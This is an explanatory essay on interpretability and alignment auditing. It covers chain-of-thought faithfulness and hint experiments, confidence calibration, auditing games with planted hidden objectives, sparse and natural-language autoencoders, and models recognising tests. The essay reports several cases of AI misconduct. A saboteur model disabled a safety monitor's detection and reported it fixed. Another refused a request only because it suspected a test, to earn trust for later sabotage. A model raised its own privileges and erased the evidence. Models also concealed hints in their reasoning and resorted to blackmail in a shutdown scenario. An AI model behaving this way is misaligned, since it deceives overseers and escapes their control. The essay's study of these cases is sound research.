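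Lindsey and colleagues also tested the "6 plus 9" feature on text that contained no written sum. The feature was active when Haiku completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This result would be hard to explain if the feature were an accident of the stand-in.

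### What the stand-in leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They write that even for these examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that the stand-in is inexact. For Haiku, its average reconstruction error was 21.7%, where 100% means it reproduced nothing useful. The researchers add error terms to each prompt's graph to make the output match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. For one malware request disguised with scrambled letters and capitals, the relevant part of the graph was almost entirely error terms. Without error terms, the largest stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer research model produced the same next token as that model on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases.

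The stand-in also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, it correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model chose B because a feature had marked B as the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention.

Finally, two networks can produce the same results by different steps. When the researchers made the same change in the stand-in and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more and more in later layers. The addition tests are good evidence for the two paths because the researchers measured Haiku's own answers. But an attribution graph guarantees nothing about other inputs, unlike the explanations that Gross and colleagues turned into proofs about small transformers.

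### Written reasoning and planted hints

An explanation is faithful if it describes what caused the output. The model's explanation that it carried the 1 was unfaithful, though harmless. Faithfulness matters more when a model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, because users and developers read that reasoning to check the model.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's written reasoning sometimes matched its computation and sometimes did not. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the root of 64, as it had written. Haiku could not compute the cosine of 23,423, and on one problem that required it, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. On another, the cosine had to be multiplied by 5 and the user said the final answer was 4, so Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to report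 a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the written reasoning arrived at those instead.

Hint experiments also check whether a model accurately explains how it reached an answer, but without examining its internal computation. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Suppose the model switches on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those cases. Its disclosure rate, which counts only the questions where it switched, is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

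In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose A on a new question, even when it was wrong. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), they never mentioned the pattern and instead wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. When the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it.

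Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models changed their answers to match a hint 10,276 times. Young judged whether the reasoning disclosed the hint in two ways, once with Claude Sonnet 4 and once with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models. The table gives rounded results for six of the 12 models.

| Model | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, by keywords and panel |
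|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks either near the top or in the middle, depending on the judge. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate is about twice what Chen and colleagues found, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a looser standard of disclosure and possibly a changed model. The models disclosed 79% of hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of those in which the model was told it had given this answer before. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so rates from different experiments are hardly comparable.

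Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words that refer to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%, so someone who read only its answers would have had no warning.

Outsiders often cannot see the reasoning of the leading closed models. The LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* covers Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and recent GPT and Gemini models, whose developers release only a summary of the reasoning, so the post's rates also reflect how the reasoning was summarized. It reports that the models disclose wrong hints more often than correct ones, though there were few usable cases with correct hints. Young cites a larger gap for DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles.

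Models that work as agents also pick up information from emails, files and web pages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one example, they asked about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model could learn the user's politics from either the user's message or a tool's output. The researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models included one less often when the information came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as chat messages.

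Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The reasoning also didn't help a monitor much. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna judge whether an answer had been slanted. It reached 0.71 to 0.73 on the ranking score used for the X-ray classifiers, where guessing gives 0.5. Access to the reasoning added at most 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when it came through a tool.

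Some of this evidence may overstate the concealment. Each question had two sides, and only 43% to 58% of the answers took the user's side, about what a model that ignored the user's politics might do. Some answers probably matched by coincidence, and in those cases the model had nothing to disclose. This problem affects Chen's and Young's design less, because it counts only answers that changed to the hinted option.

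### Reasoning the model needs

Defenders of written reasoning distinguish an explanation given after the answer from reasoning that the model needs to reach it. Haiku had already produced 95 when it described carrying the 1, so the description could not have affected the sum. But a model usually can't multiply two long numbers in one go, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) credits Scott Emmons and colleagues, and Sydney Von Arx, with observing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

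If that is right, hint experiments test written reasoning where it is weakest, because a model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything. A low disclosure rate would then be poor evidence that a model could carry out a long, difficult plan without leaving traces in the text.

Researchers can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or removed steps and checked whether the answer changed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes inserting an error and tracing its effect on the rest of the text. If the model carries the error forward, it was using that step. The results depend on the difficulty of the task, as the defence predicts. But models sometimes correct a written error without mentioning it. Boppana and colleagues also found in 2026 that a model may keep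 writing long after it has settled on its answer, so a reader can't assume that every step contributed to the answer.

Necessary reasoning can also be incomplete, which is probably the main weakness of the defence. The model needs to record intermediate results, but not its reasons for preferring one conclusion. For example, an agent that compiles a report may have to write down which documents to open, but not that it slanted the conclusion towards the user's politics.

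Faithfulness does not matter for verifying a multiplication or a proof, because people can check the written steps. It does matter when a model says that it rejected a loan application because of the applicant's income and not her address, since the steps may all be sensible and the statement still false. Changing the address and running the model again gives better evidence than the explanation does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this kind of test to explanations of ordinary model behaviour and finds many unfaithful ones without planting any hints. The interpretability tools in its evaluation brought no improvement on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

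### Stated confidence

A model can also report how sure it is of an answer, which would be useful if the reports were calibrated. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four small models for their confidence and found that they were most confident when they made things up. The AUC, which measures how well their confidence ranked correct answers above false ones, was between 0.28 and 0.36, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the ranking would have raised it to between 0.64 and 0.72, so the reports did contain information about correctness, but the same reversal may not work for another model.

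Mason and Anand also prove, under stated assumptions, that nobody can tell from text alone whether a model is being honest about what it knows. For the first part of the proof, suppose a user asks a model what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists, and in another it doesn't. Mason and Anand call the model honest if it answers correctly with probability at least 1 − ε in the first world and declines with probability at least 1 − ε in the second. The model receives only the question, so its probabilities are the same in both worlds. With ε = 0.1, it would have to answer at least 90% of the time and decline at least 90% of the time, which is impossible.

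The arithmetic is correct, but this definition requires more than honesty. A person who had never heard of the study would honestly say so in both worlds, and under this definition that answer is a failure in the first. The proof also omits that training gives a model some information about which world it is in. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku declines by default when someone asks about a person, and that features for familiar names suppress this default. It therefore answered "basketball" for Michael Jordan and declined for the invented name Michael Batkin. The mechanism can fail, as when Haiku recognised the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a paper he did not write.

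The second part concerns a supervisor who reads the text and can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking an invented answer would exceed that limit in either world, the supervisor sees the same thing in both and gives the same reward, so training cannot teach the model to answer in one world and decline in the other. Adding more supervisors who see only the same text can't help.

Mason and Anand's conclusion is close to their assumption. They checked their proofs in Lean, but the code assumes that the supervisor cannot tell the two worlds apart and derives from this assumption that the training updates are identical. They acknowledge that showing the definitions fit real models takes a separate, informal argument. The assumption is realistic for an obscure claim that would take days to investigate. It fails for a citation that anyone can look up, and it leaves out the possibility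 that a model learns to decline to answer questions the supervisor can check and then also declines to answer those the supervisor can't.

Mason and Anand get around the limit by using the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. Entropy, −Σ p·log p, measures how evenly these are spread. Two options at 50% each give an entropy of 0.69, while 90% and 10% give 0.33. They tested this on 200 questions, half of them answerable and half about things like fictional people and future events. Entropy separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 0.757. The test did not measure how well entropy separates honest answers from dishonest ones.

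The practical gain over using the text alone was modest. Without checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Checking a random 30% and correcting every error found would raise that to about 83%. Choosing which 30% to check by response length, which anyone can see, raised it to 87.6%, and choosing by entropy raised it to 90.2%.

It is also unclear whether high or low entropy indicates an invented answer. One of the paper's figure captions describes plausible inventions as having high entropy, and another describes invented answers as having low entropy. Fake citations do have lower entropy than real ones, because a model can produce a fake reference fluently but is less certain of the details of a real one. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" gives that answer with low entropy, just as it states a familiar fact, so the method becomes less useful as models become more honest.

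Mason and Anand argue that a developer could not easily train a model to fake its entropy without making its answers worse, but they leave open whether deliberate training could do it. To measure the entropy, users would need the model's probabilities, which the developers of most leading models no longer release.

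## Whether auditors can find an objective planted in a model

A language model can misdescribe how it added two numbers, so asking it about its objective would not settle what that objective is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether people could find a model's objective by investigating the model. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who did not know the objective looked for it. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up.

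### Pleasing a flawed scorer

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second trained model that scores each answer on how much people would like it. Training adjusts the language model's weights to raise these scores. The reward model learned its scoring from examples, so it can have flaws. For example, if it gives extra points to any answer that ends with a proverb, the language model can raise its score by adding proverbs, whether or not users want them.

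The model's hidden objective in the experiment was to get high scores from the reward model, including by exploiting the reward model's flaws. Marks and colleagues planted this objective partly by training the model on invented documents, a method that Sheshadri and colleagues later adopted. Marks's team also trained the model to hide the objective from people who tried to extract it.

A planted objective is hard to find because its effects can look like unrelated habits. In an example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an automated auditor suspected from a model's internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. In the auditing game, such a habit would be only a clue, because the auditor has to name the goal behind it.

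### Why the answer has to be known

When auditors examine a model in ordinary use and find nothing, either it has no hidden objective or they missed it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and an audit finds 40% of them with no false alarms. It will clear 960 models, 60 of which have a hidden objective, so a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden objective only from 10% to about 6%. An audit that found 95% of them would lower it to about 0.6%.

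A group that plants an objective in a model knows the right answer, so it can count how often auditors find it. Nobody can measure that percentage on ordinary models, because nobody has a list of their hidden objectives to compare with the auditors' findings.

Human auditors are poorly suited to such counting because a team cannot repeat a game once it has learned the answer, and there are few experts to recruit. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could chat with the model from the Marks experiment, search that model's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, but pooling the findings of many copies raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended on the data search and the interpretability tools.

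Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so the 42% may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model. A second agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours included flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two copies learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess. One method trained the model to imitate evasive replies, and a stricter one also penalised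 confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned a target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if another model judged at least one guess correct.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
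| Many forced openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the target write a user's message | 53.2% |
| Many passages of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, another model wrote the prompts in bulk. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never used it.

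One of the planted behaviours was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in chat. But when the target had to write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the target treated people from different companies, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one copy of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

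These results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Having the model continue plain text worked best on models trained on documents, which are also plain text. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Developers don't know which of these models, if any, resembles one that acquired an unwanted objective by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that real cases may be harder to audit, because planting a single behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activity.

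Allowing ten guesses also inflates the score, since in a real audit somebody would have to work out which guess was right. But Haiku 4.5 was not a leading model even when the benchmark appeared, and a stronger agent might use the same tools better.

### A blind test with saboteurs

A person usually leads the audit of a model before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit procedure on five models. They had trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left the other two benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

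Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor rewrote the monitor's detection functions to return empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed.

The automated agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but their average scores did not stand out because even the benign models misbehaved fairly often. Bowman identified those two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The agent would have caught all three if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial version of Claude at the time.

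This was an easy test because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest next testing subtler sabotage, concealment and models that notice the audit.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Auditors who have a model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One tool for reading them is the sparse autoencoder, which shares its main idea with the stand-in network that researchers used to trace Haiku's sums. The autoencoder is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, so each number helps represent many features.

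Suppose an activation has two numbers, x1 and x2, and the model uses them for three features. French text adds to x1, legal text adds to x2, and computer code subtracts equally from both. An encoder can turn the two numbers into three hidden values:

z1 = max(0, x1)
z2 = max(0, x2)
z3 = max(0, −(x1 + x2)/2)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation as (z1 − z3, z2 − z3). In the table, each feature that is present has strength 3.

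| Text | Activation | z1, z2, z3 | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (3, 0) | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) |
| French law | (3, 3) | 3, 3, 0 | (3, 3) |
| Code | (−3, −3) | 0, 0, 3 | (−3, −3) |
| Code with French comments | (0, −3) | 0, 0, 1.5 | (−1.5, −1.5) |

In the last row, the autoencoder fails to detect the French and outputs the code at half strength. Storing three features in two numbers therefore works only if features that interfere with each other rarely occur together.

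In practice, nobody knows the features in advance, so training has to find the weights of the encoder and the decoder. The usual objective is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the hidden values. The penalty is needed because many sets of hidden values can rebuild the same activation. For example, the decoder produces (3, 0) from the hidden values 3, 0 and 0, but also from 5, 2 and 2. The first set adds up to 3 and the second to 9, so training favours the first, simpler description.

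Real autoencoders are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 hidden values on activations from the small language model Gemma-2-2B. That is 32 times as many values as each activation contains. Researchers usually have another language model label so many hidden values.

The labels on a sparse autoencoder's features can help an auditor choose questions. One AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. Bulk prompting, which doesn't need the weights, succeeded in 15. Over the whole benchmark, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. For example, on a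 model that cheated on programming tests, they showed features about the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

### Good scores from random parts

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations made from 3,200 features they had chosen, some common and some rare. Four standard designs each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, and the best recovered 43%. This matters to auditors because a planted objective that is seldom active is a rare feature, the kind those three designs mostly missed.

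Nobody has a true list of a real language model's features, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with part of each held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for how well the labels fitted the features, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. In one version, the directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Even so, the gap should have been larger if the scores reliably measured whether an autoencoder had found the model's own features.

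In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of language models, much as others had done to test heat maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on these models, which had learned nothing, then used a language model to label the features. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models.

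A random network preserves some of the structure of its input, so a feature that responds to one word can appear in it and receive an accurate label. The features of trained models aren't necessarily an illusion, though. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. The label score doesn't measure that difference, so a high score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

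A correct label can also mislead people about what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features with labels related to green that were both active when a model answered that grass is green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red". Suppressing the other had no effect, because its role was to write the colour's numerical code on web pages. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to pick the influential feature from each of ten groups of similar features. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw which words and later features each one promoted.

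### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes an autoencoder whose hidden layer is ordinary language. Its two parts start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

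Auditors can read the tool's descriptions directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents equipped with the tool beat the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data. But a description can earn the reward without being true, because it only has to help the second copy find the right activation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a model acting as monitor could pick out the true description of an activation. For each of 40 conversations, the monitor compared the true description with descriptions of eight other activations, and it preferred the true one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent descriptions in which the researchers had falsified one, two or four claims, it preferred the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

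Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations help with auditing tasks. They had the small model Qwen3-8B guess the historical period of a book, the age group of a blogger and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions contained information that was present in the activations but that the model could not give when asked directly.

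Another task was to tell from a description whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better autoencoder design improved the descriptions for this task. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, auditors will still have to rerun the model without the hint.

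They also reduced the number of false claims by adding a short training stage in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. That language model could judge only claims that the text confirmed or refuted. Auditors are mostly interested in claims about things the text doesn't reveal, such as a motive, and the added training hasn't been shown to make those claims more accurate.

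Developers already use these descriptions in investigations. Bazzani and Mossing recount how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer, then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions, it did so to avoid detection. Anyone with the logs can confirm the deletion. The motive is plausible, but the descriptions are weak evidence for it unless another method supports it, because the tool that produces them sometimes invents details. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

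### Models that recognise a test

All the audits above observe a model while somebody is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 out of 100 tests, auditors will see about two failures and estimate a rate of 2%. Running 10,000 tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 20%, because the model can detect the distribution shift between tests and real use.

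In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, a supposed employee pressed one of the saboteur models to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur wrote out reasoning about whether the situation was real or a test, and wrote that refusing in a test might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. An auditor who had seen only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

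Models often recognise tests even when nobody trained them to sabotage anything. Anthropic's researchers use a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and declines to blackmail anyone. When the researchers amplified a feature related to acting out of desperation, it resorted to blackmail. Neither blackmail induced in this way nor a refusal in a scenario the model recognises as a test shows what it would do in a real case.

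Auditors can set aside transcripts in which a model says it suspects a test, but models do not always mention the suspicion. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it thought it was being tested, although it had not said so. Bazzani and Mossing report similar behavior during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

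Developers' latest reports suggest that models are getting better at such silent reasoning. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

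Even with full access to a model's weights, auditors cannot be sure of finding every behaviour somebody has planted in it.

### Anthropic's change of direction

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had argued that looking inside models might let people block every method of bypassing the models' safeguards, whereas today they can only discover these methods one at a time.

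On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason he gave was the decline of readable reasoning. Another was that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving feasible. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

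The change makes sense for a company that has to investigate incidents now. But it gives up, for now, the one approach that might justify saying a model has no hidden objective. A partial tool can find an objective, as the successful teams did in 2025, but when it finds nothing, there may still be one in the part it doesn't cover.

Others think a complete account is closer than it seems. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they mistakenly believed that single neurons mixed unrelated concepts. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B,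 he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. If he is right, people can study the network directly, without first training an autoencoder to separate the concepts.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*. Some people at OpenAI called the essay a historic moment, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely good. Mowshowitz considers it important but partly overstated. A 2023 project had rated only 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, and he points out that this figure and Cammarata's come from different measurements. Cammarata says his figure depends on where one sets the threshold for "one thing".

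Labelling what each neuron does would also not explain how billions of connections combine the neurons' outputs into an answer, and the two "green" features show that a good label can easily hide a difference in effect. Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates as in a crossword, where each solved word constrains its neighbours. He therefore thinks explaining a whole network may be easier than picking out a single vague concept such as deception, although he calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".
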